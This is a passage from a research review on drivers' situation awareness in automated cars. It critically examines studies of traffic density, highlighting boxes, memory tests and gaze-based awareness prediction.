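Figures like these can arise even if drivers carry nothing over from one stop to the next. Suppose half of the targets are easy and drivers notice them 80% of the time at each stop, while the other half are hard and drivers notice them 20% of the time. Most of the targets that drivers notice at the first stop are then easy ones, and drivers notice 68% of their twins at the second. They notice only 32% of the twins of targets they missed. These numbers are close to the 69.0% and 36.8% in the experiment. The simplest explanation is that road users are easier to notice in some positions at an intersection than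 in others.

### Whether dense traffic made it worse

The drop from 69.0% to 59.5% is the paper's closest result to a measure of the effect of traffic density without boxes, but it is weak evidence that heavy traffic reduces awareness. The paper does not test the drop for statistical significance. The percentages imply roughly 40 answers each, so the drop amounts to about four answers, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of nearly 0.4.

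It also covers only targets that drivers had noticed at the twin intersection. A better test would compare accuracy in light and dense traffic for all the targets without boxes. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the published numbers allow a rough version. Twenty drivers each gave answers on eight targets at each density, for a total of 320 answers at the later freeze. If half of those targets had boxes, there were 80 answers for each combination of density and display.

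Only one set of whole numbers out of 80 fits the light-traffic percentages. Without boxes, drivers had high awareness of 42 targets at the early freeze and still had it for 29 of them at the later one. They had low awareness of the other 38 at the early freeze, but their awareness of 14 of those rose to high. At the later freeze, they therefore had high awareness of 43 of the 80 targets, or 54%. The overall accuracy of 52% corresponds to about 83 correct answers out of 160, which leaves about 40 out of 80, or 50%, for dense traffic. This estimate assumes that the researchers counted a correct answer and high awareness in the same way.

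| Targets with high awareness at the later freeze (reconstructed) | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 43 of 80 (54%) | 54 of 80 (68%) |
| Dense traffic | about 40 of 80 (50%) | about 42 of 80 (53%) |

By this calculation, adding five distractors lowered awareness of the targets by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 12, calculated as if the answers were independent, although each driver gave several. The experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 20 points. In the laboratory, tripling the number of distractor discs lowered performance by nine points, and the simulator data are as consistent with an effect of that size on the road as with no effect.

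The results count against the possibility that drivers could remember only a fixed number of road users and picked them at random. If that were so, doubling the number present should have halved their score on the targets, from 54% to 27%, and a fall that large lies outside the interval. Drivers may have prioritized the targets over the distractors, as a supervising driver should. Or they may have named more regions when the intersection looked busier, and hit more targets by guessing. Telling these two explanations apart would require the false-alarm rate, which is missing.

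### A car that was standing still

Because the car had stopped, the drivers had a steady view and time to look around. A driver supervising a moving car has less time. At the experiment's speed limit of 25 mph, a car covers the last 40 m before an intersection in about 3.6 seconds. Divided evenly, that leaves 0.7 seconds for each of five road users and less than 0.4 seconds for each of ten. Traffic density could matter far more in a moving car than it did at a stop sign.

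The only danger was that the car might set off too early, so drivers could reasonably have relaxed until it moved. To catch that mistake, they would have needed to know who was still crossing when the car began to pull away, but the freeze came before then. The questions also did not test whether drivers understood who was in the way or when the way would be clear. The paper does not report how often drivers pressed the brake, and they would have had little reason to brake because the car drove correctly.

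The task was easier than real supervision in one respect, because the display included an arrow showing the car's heading, which may have helped drivers identify which road users were about to become relevant.

### Looking time and awareness

Drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers correlated how long a driver looked at a target with whether the driver later placed it correctly. The correlation was 0.12 (p = 0.03), so looking time accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in accuracy. The p-value is what one would expect from 320 independent answers, but the answers came from 20 people, so the evidence for even this small correlation is weaker than it appears.

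The way the researchers measured looking may explain much of the weakness. Their analysis of looking time covered only the extra second before the later freeze, so a driver who had studied a pedestrian for two seconds and then looked away would have scored zero. To count as looking, the gaze also had to stay within 2.5° of the target's centre for at least 120 milliseconds. For a car passing 8 m away, 2.5° is about 35 cm, so a driver looking at its front wheel would not have counted as looking at the car. Gao and colleagues' conference slides give a looser limit of 4.1°, which is still only 57 cm at that distance. The figure of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of whether drivers knew of the road users they had looked at earlier in the stop.

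### What the boxes changed

The researchers were mainly interested in the boxes, and they concluded that highlighting can help in light traffic and do harm in dense traffic. They tested each of the eight targets separately at each density, so there were 16 comparisons for every measure. For each target, about ten drivers saw the box and about ten others did not.

With 16 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 56% if the boxes have no effect and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.003. The table lists every result for an individual target that the paper reports as significant. "Far" and "near" refer to the side of the intersection.

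| Measure | Target | Traffic | Effect of the box | p | Below 0.003? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Far-centre pedestrian | Light | Higher | <0.0001 | Yes |
| Accuracy | Far-right car | Light | Higher | 0.02 | No |
| Accuracy | Far-centre car | Dense | Lower | 0.02 | No |
| Accuracy | Near-centre car | Dense | Lower | 0.02 | No |
| Looking time | Far-centre pedestrian | Light | Longer | 0.02 | No |
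| Low awareness became high | Far-centre pedestrian | Light | More often | 0.0007 | Yes |
| High awareness stayed high | Far-centre pedestrian | Light | More often | 0.03 | No |
| High awareness stayed high | Near-centre car | Dense | Less often | 0.02 | No |

Only the results for the far-centre pedestrian in light traffic remain significant. With about ten drivers in each group, a p-value below 0.0001 requires a gap of at least eight drivers in ten, so nearly everyone must have missed this pedestrian without the box and reported them with it. That is plausible, because someone on the far side of an intersection is small in the driver's view and easy to overlook. The second significant result uses the same answers at the later freeze, so it does not independently confirm the first.

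The losses for the two central cars in dense traffic are not significant after the correction. The correction is strict, and Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction effect*, point out that such corrections make researchers more likely to miss real effects. Three accuracy results at 0.02 among the remaining 15 are also more than chance would usually produce. But the two losses came from the same drivers answering the same question at the same freeze, so a brief lapse by a few of them would lower the results for both cars. The losses are a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

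Garofalo and colleagues also describe an error that applies to the conclusion about density. Researchers often infer that two conditions differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, but they need to test the difference between the two effects directly. In the reconstructed counts, the boxes raised awareness by 14 points in light traffic and by about 3 points in dense traffic. The difference between those gains is 11 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to 33, so across all targets the experiment does not establish that traffic density changes the boxes' effect on awareness. The evidence is stronger for the far-centre pedestrian, because the gain was large in light traffic and there was no significant gain in dense traffic.

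### Why a box might hide a car

Gao and colleagues suggest that workload explains the losses. Dense traffic already keeps drivers busy, the boxes give them more to process, and cars in the centre of the view are so conspicuous that a box brings no benefit to offset the extra processing. They did not measure workload, so this explanation is untested, and the losses themselves may be due to chance.

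The researchers' other results do not fit well with the idea that the boxes overloaded drivers in dense traffic. Overload should have lowered awareness of the targets in general, but awareness was about 53% with boxes and 50% without, so gains on other targets made up for the losses on the two cars. The researchers also mention narrowed attention, in which an overloaded driver might fix on one box and neglect the rest. Drivers should then have looked longer at some boxed target in dense traffic, but the researchers found no significant increase for any of them.

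Some evidence also suggests that overlays can make the task easier. In an online experiment with 32 people, Colley (2021) tested a simulated windscreen display that coloured in the objects the car had recognised. The display reduced cognitive load and increased situation awareness. This result does not refute the workload explanation, because colouring in a scene differs from drawing boxes around three road users for one second, but it is a reason not to assume that the boxes added load.

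Another possibility is that graphics in the middle of the view draw attention away from what lies behind them. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), drivers on a real road did tasks on a head-up display, which projects graphics into the view ahead. They missed more in the centre of their view than at the edge, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, and many failed to notice a brake light while looking straight at it. The losses in the simulator were also in the centre. However, the drivers on the road were doing a separate task, whereas the boxes in the simulator surrounded the cars that drivers had to report.

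The losses could even be errors of position, because both central cars were moving when the simulation froze. At half the speed limit, a car travels more than 5 m in a second, about a third of the way across one of these intersections. Zhu and colleagues had already recognised this problem in the laboratory's earlier data, and marked targets that crossed the border of a region in the last second because drivers might place them wrongly. The movement alone would affect cars with and without boxes equally. But if drivers remembered a car as being where its box suddenly appeared, they would later name that region, and the researchers would record a car they had seen as missed. The researchers could test this by checking whether the drivers' full answers named the region next to the correct one.

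## What drivers remember of light and heavy traffic during automated driving

In the simulator experiment at intersections, extra traffic made no clear difference to what drivers knew. Several other experiments measured how much of the surrounding traffic people could reconstruct from memory after watching it for a few seconds, and three of these varied the amount of traffic. Most used motorway scenes. Most also simulated Level 3 automation, so they show how drivers build up awareness from nothing after a takeover request, whereas a driver supervising Level 2 automation should already have been watching the traffic.

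### Putting the cars back on the road

Gugerty (1997), in *Situation awareness during driving*, showed people animated driving scenes that lasted 18 to 35 seconds and contained three to eight other cars. After each scene, they marked the cars' positions on an overhead view of the road. Their marks were less accurate when there were more cars. When there were too many cars to monitor, people used cues such as a car's location to concentrate on the ones that could become dangerous. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, note that people remembered the most hazardous cars best.

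If supervising drivers do the same, a lower overall score in heavy traffic makes little difference to safety. However, Gugerty also found that people remembered potentially hazardous cars less accurately when they watched the scene as passengers than when they controlled the car with arrow keys. Someone whose car steers itself is in some ways closer to a passenger than to a driver, so automation may weaken the focus on hazardous cars that protects drivers in heavy traffic. But unlike supervising drivers, Gugerty's passengers had no duty to step in.

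Lu and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Mackenzie and Harris in which, by contrast, people who were driving detected hazards more slowly than people who only watched a video. Both findings can be true, because steering takes up attention that a viewer can spend on searching, but it may also give a driver more reason to remember where a threatening car is.

Memory tests are useful only if what people can report resembles the knowledge they act on, so Gugerty also measured awareness indirectly, by how well people performed the driving task. People who did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, and Gugerty concluded that drivers' knowledge of nearby cars is largely explicit, meaning they can report it.

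### From four cars to six

Lu and colleagues adapted the method to automated driving. Their 34 participants were mostly men in their twenties at an engineering university. They watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars, visible through the windscreen or in three mirrors. After each clip, participants placed between one and eight cars on a view from above and marked each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. The researchers left out two people who had used their hands and fingers as a memory aid.

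Reconstructions improved with viewing time, but some parts of the scene took much longer than others.

| Part of the scene | Viewing time beyond which the researchers found no significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Lane of each car | 3 s |
| Number of cars | 7 s |
| Position of each car | 12 s |
| Relative speed of each car | Still improving at 20 s |

The figure of 7 seconds for the number of cars is probably too low. The published effect sizes imply a p-value of about 0.005 for the improvement between 7 and 20 seconds, which is not significant only because the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.0033 to correct for 15 comparisons. The improvement between 7 and 12 seconds is significant even at that threshold.

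Judgements of speed improved slowly partly because of how the researchers built the clips. The other cars' speeds differed from the participant's own by at most 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), and in some cases by only half that. If a car 60 m ahead is 1.25 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by just over a metre in the first second and is still 35 m after 20 seconds. Such a car is hard to classify but poses little immediate danger. A stationary car 60 m ahead would be about two seconds from impact, and drivers would see that it was slower in far less than 20 seconds.

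Every car also stayed in view for the whole clip, except for moments in the blind spot, so a longer clip gave more time to look at the same few cars. On a city street, road users enter and leave view, and a driver may not see any of them for as long as 12 seconds.

*A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic* (Coster, 2015) compares scenes with four and six cars in the same experiment. Participants reconstructed the six-car scenes less well, found them harder, and were less inclined to agree that they had enough time. The effect on performance was strongest in the hit percentage. With four cars, extra viewing time stopped helping sooner, which Coster takes as a possible sign that people need less time to become fully aware of a quieter scene.

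Some of the scores would have worsened with more traffic even if participants had remembered each car equally well. One of these, the total distance error, adds up how far the reconstructed cars were from their true positions. An average error of 10 m per car gives a total of 40 m with four cars and 60 m with six. The score can also barely penalize forgetting a car, because one placed car can be matched to two real ones. Forgetting a car that was 10 m behind a correctly placed one adds only 10 m to the error, while remembering a distant car but placing it 20 m too close adds 20 m.

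When there are more cars to report, participants also have more time to forget them. Lu and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis by Gugerty showing that people tend to forget where cars were while still reporting them. If it takes five seconds to place a car with the on-screen sliders, a participant starts on the last of four cars after 15 seconds and on the last of six after 25. Part of the effect of traffic in such tests may therefore come from forgetting after the road has disappeared from view, when a real driver would still be looking at it.

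The experiment compared quiet traffic with traffic that was only moderate. The busier clips showed six cars spread over 200 m of a three-lane road, or 10 per kilometre in each lane. At 100 km/h, that is a flow of about 1,000 vehicles per lane per hour, roughly half of what a motorway lane can carry. The results may therefore not hold for a crowded road.

### Four cars out of five, five cars out of ten

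Heavy traffic can seem to raise or lower a driver's awareness, depending on whether researchers count the cars the driver recalls or calculate the share recalled. Suppose a driver recalls four of five cars on a quiet road and five of ten on a busy one. The driver recalls one more car on the busy road, but the share recalled falls from 80% to 50%.

Whether the number or the share of cars remembered matters for safety depends on how the driver came to remember them. Suppose one car in each scene is on a collision path. If the driver remembers cars at random, the chance of remembering the dangerous one equals the share remembered, which is 80% on the quiet road and 50% on the busy one. The driver is therefore less likely to remember the dangerous car on the busy road, despite remembering more cars there.

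If the driver picks out the dangerous car first, as Gugerty's results suggest people try to do, they remember it on both roads. A driver who watches only the road ahead would miss a car approaching quickly from behind on either road, but could still recall four of five cars on one and five of ten on the other. All three drivers can therefore have the same scores, even though one always knows about the dangerous car and another never does.

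We cannot tell these drivers apart from a single scene, because anyone may remember a particular car by luck. If drivers recall five of ten cars in each of 100 busy scenes, one who remembers at random would recall the dangerous car about 50 times. A driver who recalls it 90 times must be selecting it, and one who recalls it 10 times must be systematically overlooking it.

### Whether drivers remember the car that blocks their way

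An experiment in Lu (2020), *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, can be used to check recall at the positions that mattered most. Thirty-two students watched motorway clips of 1 to 20 seconds with five other cars, or six in the longest clips. In 16 of the 28 clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill. By the end of the clip it was about 20 m away, too close for the participant's car to stop in time. Cars in the neighbouring lanes blocked escape to the left, the right, both sides or neither. Participants first chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing. They then rated the danger and reconstructed the scene.

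Overall, the reconstructions were rough. Participants got the number of cars wrong by 1.1 on average. Their total distance error was 47% of the cars' combined distance from the participant's own car, or about 19 m for a car 40 m away.

Participants did better on the cars that blocked an escape. Lu counted how often they placed a car in each neighbouring lane within 10 m of their own, ahead or behind. Across all the emergency clips combined, they placed one in 84% of the blocked lanes, but also in 52% of the free lanes. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.95 and a criterion (c) of about −0.5, so participants could tell blocked lanes from free ones to some extent but leaned strongly towards reporting a car.

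Many of these false alarms were probably distance errors. Every lane contained at least one car, and participants in the earlier experiment had tended to underestimate how far away cars were. If a participant remembered a car 15 m away as 8 m away, it would count as blocking a lane that was free. Participants also had up to 15 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and rate the danger before starting the reconstruction, which gave their memory time to fade.

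Participants often placed cars in positions that conflicted with the decision they had just made. In 42 of the 99 cases where they correctly chose to swerve left, they then placed a car right beside their own in the left lane. Lu interprets such cases as a gap between the awareness that people act on and the awareness they can report, whereas Gugerty had found that the two agreed reasonably well. Distance errors could explain much of the conflict, because a participant may have seen that the lane was free and later placed the nearest car a few metres too close.

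Participants' overall errors for the number and position of cars also had almost no correlation with their share of correct decisions (0.01 for number and −0.07 for position). With 32 participants, correlations near zero are uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction, so a moderate relationship remains possible. For relative speed the correlation was −0.43, so people who judged speeds more accurately tended to decide better. This makes sense because a driver who is about to swerve needs to know whether the car in the next lane is catching up.

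Participants placed cars less accurately in their reconstructions of 1-second clips when the car ahead was braking, but Lu found no reliable difference for clips of three seconds or more. At the end of the 1-second clips, only 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when the car ahead was braking, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. One obvious danger can thus keep a driver who has just looked up from finding out about the others.

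All the road users in these clips were cars, and people may not remember other vehicles equally well. In a simulator study of manual driving at the University of Nottingham, drivers seemed to look in the right places as they approached a junction, but on 20 occasions they could not remember one of the oncoming vehicles. The forgotten vehicle was a motorcycle in 14 of these cases, a car in four and a goods vehicle in two. An overall recall score would give all 20 failures equal weight, although a collision with a motorcycle is far more likely to kill someone.

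### City streets and the feeling of having seen enough

Motorway clips leave out pedestrians and crossing traffic, but *Understanding drivers’ situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025) covers urban roads as well as highways, each with high and low traffic density. In this laboratory experiment, 39 people had 3 seconds, 10 seconds or as long as they felt they needed to build up awareness after a takeover request. They then took a freeze-probe test and rated their own awareness and how safe they felt.

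Traffic density and road type had statistically significant effects on test scores, self-ratings and perceived safety, but statistical significance does not show how large an effect is. The times that people chose for themselves are easier to interpret. They averaged between 10 and 13 seconds and were longest in dense traffic and on urban roads. People therefore judged that the most demanding scenes needed up to about three seconds more than the easiest.

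People were not very reliable at judging when they had seen enough. They scored highest on the test when they had exactly 10 seconds, although those who could choose their own time took at least as long on average. Some of those who could choose may have stopped well before 10 seconds because they believed they had seen enough. People's self-ratings did not reflect the difference in scores, as they did not differ significantly between the 10-second and free conditions. People rated themselves lower only in the 3-second condition.

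Lu and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Participants who said they had too little time or found the task difficult did not make significantly larger errors than the others. Coster reports that people in that experiment did notice that six cars were harder than four. They can therefore sense that a scene is demanding, but they seem unable to judge how much of it they have missed.

The same weakness affects studies that rely on self-ratings alone. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had people ride in a simulated Level 3 car and play Tetris on a tablet between takeover requests. Every 30 seconds, participants rated their awareness from 0 to 3. Some watched videos of automated cars failing before driving in fog, while others watched videos of them avoiding hazards before driving in sunshine. In one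 of the two drives, the car gave one false alarm and missed one hazard.

Avetisyan and colleagues recruited 67 people and analysed data from 44, because some of the equipment had malfunctioned. They did not vary traffic density. Their software used eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and personal characteristics to estimate how aware participants felt, and its estimates correlated at 0.78 with participants' own ratings. How aware people felt may differ from what they knew about the street, so a car that used such software to check on its driver could overestimate the awareness of someone who felt well informed but had missed a pedestrian.

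### Traffic behind the car

British rules for the Automated Lane Keeping System, a type of motorway automation, require the person in the driver's seat to take over within 10 seconds of a request. Lu and colleagues' participants, who had nothing else to do, took 7 to 12 seconds to work out the number and positions of a few cars. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a study in which 97 people each made eight automated drives of two to four minutes in driving simulators at two universities. They watched a film, played Tetris, read a magazine, solved puzzles, drank, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing in particular until the car asked them to take over.

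In half of the experiment's scenarios, the car was travelling at 68 mph in light traffic and approaching roadworks. In the other half, it was moving at 37 mph in congestion that then cleared. People took over less consistently at the roadworks, and more slowly by less than half a second. But the scenarios also differed in speed and in what people had to do. At the roadworks they had to notice signs and slow down, whereas when the congestion cleared they had to speed up with the surrounding traffic. The results therefore don't show that light traffic makes drivers less aware. In the congested scenario, traffic was already thinning out when the car asked people to take over, so the experiment did not test takeovers in steadily dense traffic.

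The study showed more clearly that participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request and looked mainly at the road ahead and the speedometer. The researchers suggest that people may not have known where to find the information they needed. The task may also have encouraged this, because participants only had to adjust their speed and didn't have to change lanes. The researchers did not test which vehicles people knew about, but someone who has been reading a magazine and does not look in the mirrors can know very little about the traffic behind.

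Drivers can also lose track of vehicles behind them without looking away from the road. In 2014, Heenan and colleagues tested how conversation affects drivers in a simulator. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Hands-Free Phones Are A Driving Danger*, drivers who were talking were worse at estimating the distance to vehicles behind them and more likely to place a vehicle in the wrong lane. They also missed some vehicles entirely. These participants were driving manually, and the results do not show how the number of vehicles changes the effect. But supervising drivers can also talk, and a cyclist riding up beside the car as it begins to turn comes from behind, the direction these participants monitored least well.

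## Whether looking at a road user means being aware of it

Memory tests interrupt the drive, and drivers may forget a road user before they can report it. An eye tracker avoids both problems because it records where drivers look as they drive. Engineers are trying to use these recordings to track continuously what the driver has noticed. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes software that combines images from a driver-facing camera and a road-facing camera to identify which object the driver is looking at. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) goes further and treats the point of gaze as an indication of the driver's awareness of surrounding traffic.

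Drivers can look at a road user without noticing them, and can notice someone in peripheral vision without looking at them. If either happens often, a car cannot reliably detect from its driver's gaze whether the driver has missed a cyclist. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from people driving manually.

### Ninety-one left turns in Delft

In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) tested the link between gaze and awareness on real streets. Thirteen men, all staff or students of a university department in Delft, each drove a Toyota Prius manually and made seven left turns at complex urban intersections, where they had to give way to oncoming traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Four cameras inside the car tracked the driver's eyes, and two on the windscreen located other road users.

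After each turn, the driver parked and looked at a set of pictures on the car's display. On average, eight of the pictures showed road users from the intersection the driver had just crossed. Another twelve were decoys taken earlier at the same intersection. The driver selected the pictures they recognised. Parking and preparing the pictures took about a minute, so the test relied on memory, but nobody had to answer questions while driving.

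One of the researchers later judged which road users had been relevant, mainly by the rules of priority. Road users counted as relevant if either they or the driver had to give way to the other, and as irrelevant if they had left before the driver arrived or were still far away when the driver left. This definition resembles one based on crossing paths, but it depends on one person's judgement.

| | Relevant road users | Irrelevant road users |
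|---|---|---|
| Driver looked within 2° of them | 72.8% | 27.8% |
| Average total time the driver looked at them | 0.96 s | 0.24 s |
| Driver later recognised their picture | 36.1% | 19.4% |

Drivers clearly looked more at the road users who mattered, but they never looked directly at about a quarter of them and failed to recognise nearly two thirds.

### Why drivers may have seen road users they did not recognise

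Stapel and colleagues conclude that the low recognition rates must underestimate what drivers were aware of. They noted no unsafe driving in any of the 91 turns, which would be surprising if drivers had been unaware of most of the people they had to give way to.

One reason is the one-minute delay. Another is that the pictures tested memory for appearance, whereas a driver waiting to turn needs to know where a car is and how fast it is coming. In one example, the driver picked a dummy picture of a silver Volkswagen instead of the picture of a silver Toyota that had really been there. The driver may well have seen the Toyota and remembered only that a silver car had passed.

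The results for different kinds of road user fit this explanation. Drivers looked directly at 79% of the relevant cars but recognised only 34% of them. They looked directly at 7 of the 14 relevant pedestrians but recognised 9. Pedestrians probably look more different from one another than cars do, so their pictures are easier to recognise, although 14 pedestrians is a very small sample.

Drivers also had a strong bias towards leaving pictures unselected. They selected 29.1% of the real pictures and 6.7% of the dummies, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.95 and a criterion (c) of about 1.0. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have selected about 68% of the real pictures and 32% of the dummies. The recognition rate therefore depends heavily on how sure drivers wanted to be before they selected a picture.

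### Gaze as a clue to relevance and to memory

Stapel and colleagues used statistical models to test what a car could infer from a driver's gaze. The models used how long and how closely the driver had looked at a road user to predict whether that road user was relevant. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less useful for predicting whether the driver had recognised a road user. Their accuracy was 72.8%, but always answering "not recognised" would have been 70.7% accurate. They identified only 44 of the 207 road users whom drivers recognised.

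The published counts also allow a comparison of road users by how close the driver's gaze came to them.

| Closest the driver's gaze came | Relevant road users recognised | Irrelevant road users recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2° | 103 of 257 (40%) | 21 of 98 (21%) |
| 2° to 10° | 27 of 64 (42%) | 26 of 122 (21%) |
| More than 10° | 6 of 32 (19%) | 24 of 133 (18%) |

Among relevant road users, drivers recognised 40% of those they had looked at directly and 34% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider among all road users, at 35% and 24%, but most of it arose because the road users drivers looked at were more often relevant. Whether drivers' gaze came within about 10° of a road user does seem to have mattered, but that conclusion is based on only 32 relevant road users outside this range.

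Noise in the picture test could have hidden a modest benefit of looking directly at a road user, but the test still showed a large difference between relevant and irrelevant road users. That difference may not be due to attention alone, because the relevant ones may also have been closer to the car or in view for longer.

Drivers turning left tend to look left, and the researchers classed people on the pavement and cycle path to the right as irrelevant. Part of the link between gaze and relevance may therefore come from drivers looking where they were steering, which a supervising driver has less need to do.

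Relevance would also be harder to infer from gaze in dense traffic. Half of the road users in the gaze analysis were relevant, so 72% of those whom drivers looked at directly were relevant. If a busier intersection had 5 relevant and 20 irrelevant road users, and drivers looked at the same share of each group as in Delft, they would look at about 3.6 relevant and 5.6 irrelevant ones. Only about 40% of the road users they looked at would then be relevant, even though drivers would be just as selective as before.

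### Noticing someone without looking at them

Drivers recognised 30 (18%) of the 165 road users that their gaze never came within 10° of. They selected 6.7% of the dummies, and at that rate they would select about 11 of 165 road users by mistake. Drivers therefore seem to have actually recognised about 19 road users without any recorded look in their direction.

Some of these drivers may have looked. The researchers measured gaze only while the car's cameras, which covered a view 62° wide, were tracking the road user. A driver who glanced at a cyclist on the left before the cyclist entered that view would count as never having looked. The researchers also used only the horizontal direction of gaze, so a driver looking down at the dashboard could count as looking at a car straight ahead.

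On the other hand, peripheral vision is good at detecting movement but poor at detail, so it is hard to recognise a picture of something seen only that way. A driver might notice a cyclist approaching from the corner of an eye but be unable to pick out that cyclist's picture later. The share of road users noticed in this way could therefore be higher than 18%, at least where no other objects are close enough to cause visual crowding.

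A car would therefore sometimes be wrong to treat everyone the driver had not looked at as unnoticed. The evidence is limited for relevant road users, who made up only 6 of the 30 recognised from more than 10° away from the driver's gaze. Drivers recognised relevant road users about half as often beyond 10° as within it, so a relevant road user far from the driver's gaze is still a reasonable cause for concern.

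### Reporting road users at the moment of noticing

Drivers who report each road user immediately have no time to forget it. Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, had 20 people drive manually in virtual reality and press a button on the steering wheel as soon as they noticed a vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler. One set of four buttons was for vehicles and another was for pedestrians and two-wheelers, with each button in a set indicating a different direction. They recorded 80 drives of about four minutes each, and every route included at least one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian jaywalking.

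The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which road users the driver had reported. It received an image showing only where the road users were, together with a map of where the driver had looked in the last ten seconds. The map showed older points more faintly and excluded the rapid eye movements between fixations, when people take in little new information. For each road user, the network predicted "aware" or "unaware". The researchers tested it on people whose data they had not used for training.

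Zhu and colleagues had made similar predictions from their paused-video experiment with 44 people and 28 target road users. Their model combined gaze with features of each road user, such as how much they stood out from the background, how they moved and whether their path crossed the car's.

| Way of predicting awareness | Accuracy in Biswas and colleagues' data | Accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' data |
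|---|---|---|
| Always answer "unaware" | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Answer "aware" if the driver looked at the road user | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model (simplified in Biswas and colleagues' test) | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| Biswas and colleagues' neural network | 72.3% | not tested |

In both experiments, the rule that looking means awareness did worse than always answering "unaware". Gaze may still be useful, however. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a road user continued to count as noticed once the driver had reported it, but the rule considered only the last ten seconds of gaze. The rule could therefore be marked wrong for a van that the driver had looked at and reported fifteen seconds earlier. The rule also required the gaze to land exactly on the road user, which is difficult to measure for a distant pedestrian.

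Zhu and colleagues' version of the rule counted a road user as seen if the driver's gaze stayed within 2.5° of them for more than 120 milliseconds. They also varied these limits, and over the full range the measure would rank a noticed road user above a missed one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best models reached about 76%. Gaze therefore carries information about awareness, but a fixed limit can lose most of it.

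Adding more detailed gaze measures alone raised the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' model only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Adding the road user's features raised it to 69.9%. Some road users are easier to notice than others, and a model can make good guesses about the driver's awareness from that alone. This is a weakness for safety, because a model that has learned that drivers usually notice a conspicuous pedestrian crossing ahead will tend to predict that a particular driver has noticed them too, and it will be wrong when that driver is distracted.

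Biswas and colleagues' network may have used a similar shortcut. Road users whom drivers had not reported were usually further away, so the network could have learned to label small, distant ones as "unaware". The researchers did not test it without gaze data, which would have shown how much it relied on this shortcut. Gaze data evidently helped, because accuracy fell from 72% to 65% when the network received only five seconds of it.

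The button test is an imperfect measure of awareness because it counted drivers who were too busy to press a button as unaware, and having to report everyone may have made drivers search more thoroughly than usual. The network also failed to identify 23% of the road users whom drivers had not reported, and a warning system would need to find these people.

Neither experiment shows whether gaze predicts awareness less well in dense traffic. Biswas and colleagues allowed only one new road user of each type to appear from each direction at an intersection, because otherwise they could not have told which one a button press referred to. Zhu and colleagues' scenes contained 7.5 road users on average. They gave their model the number of road users, but did not report how that number affected awareness or the accuracy of the model's predictions.

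### Looking at a motorcycle and failing to report it

A more serious problem arises when a driver looks at a road user and then acts as if they were not there. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (2019) describes 16 cases in which a driver at a junction failed to report an approaching motorcycle. In 11 of them, the driver's gaze had rested on the motorcycle for at least 60 milliseconds, while in the other 5 the driver had never looked at it.

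The researchers compared these 11 failures with times when the same drivers correctly reported a motorcycle. Drivers looked at the unreported motorcycles 1.09 times on average and at the reported ones 1.36 times. Neither this difference nor the difference in total looking time was significant. With only 11 comparisons, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but a car could hardly have used these measures to tell the failures from the successes.

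The title suggests that the drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it. They may instead have looked at it without registering what it was. Gaze recordings cannot easily distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. A driver who forgets the motorcycle needs to look again before the car moves off, whereas one who never registered it needs more time or a clearer view. In either case, a supervising driver may let the car pull out in front of the motorcycle, and a monitoring system that counted the earlier look as awareness would not warn them about it.

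### More time for billboards

Automation may also change how much people take in when they look at something. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, had 27 people drive on a simulated highway for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with Level 2 automation. In the automated drive, they had to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. Each drive passed ten billboards with company logos. Afterwards, participants took a surprise test on which logos they had seen.

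| | Manual driving | Level 2 automation |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.15 | 5.80 |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.43 | 6.00 |
| Share of looked-at billboards recognised | 51% | 70% |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.2 s | 6.3 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |

People looked at more billboards when the car drove itself, and remembered more of those they looked at. They rated the automated drive as much less mentally demanding, so they probably had spare attention. A system calibrated on how often people recognize what they looked at during manual driving would have underestimated what these people knew about the billboards. Longer looks may explain part of the improvement in memory, because people spent about 1.1 seconds on each billboard they looked at, compared with about 0.8 seconds in manual driving.

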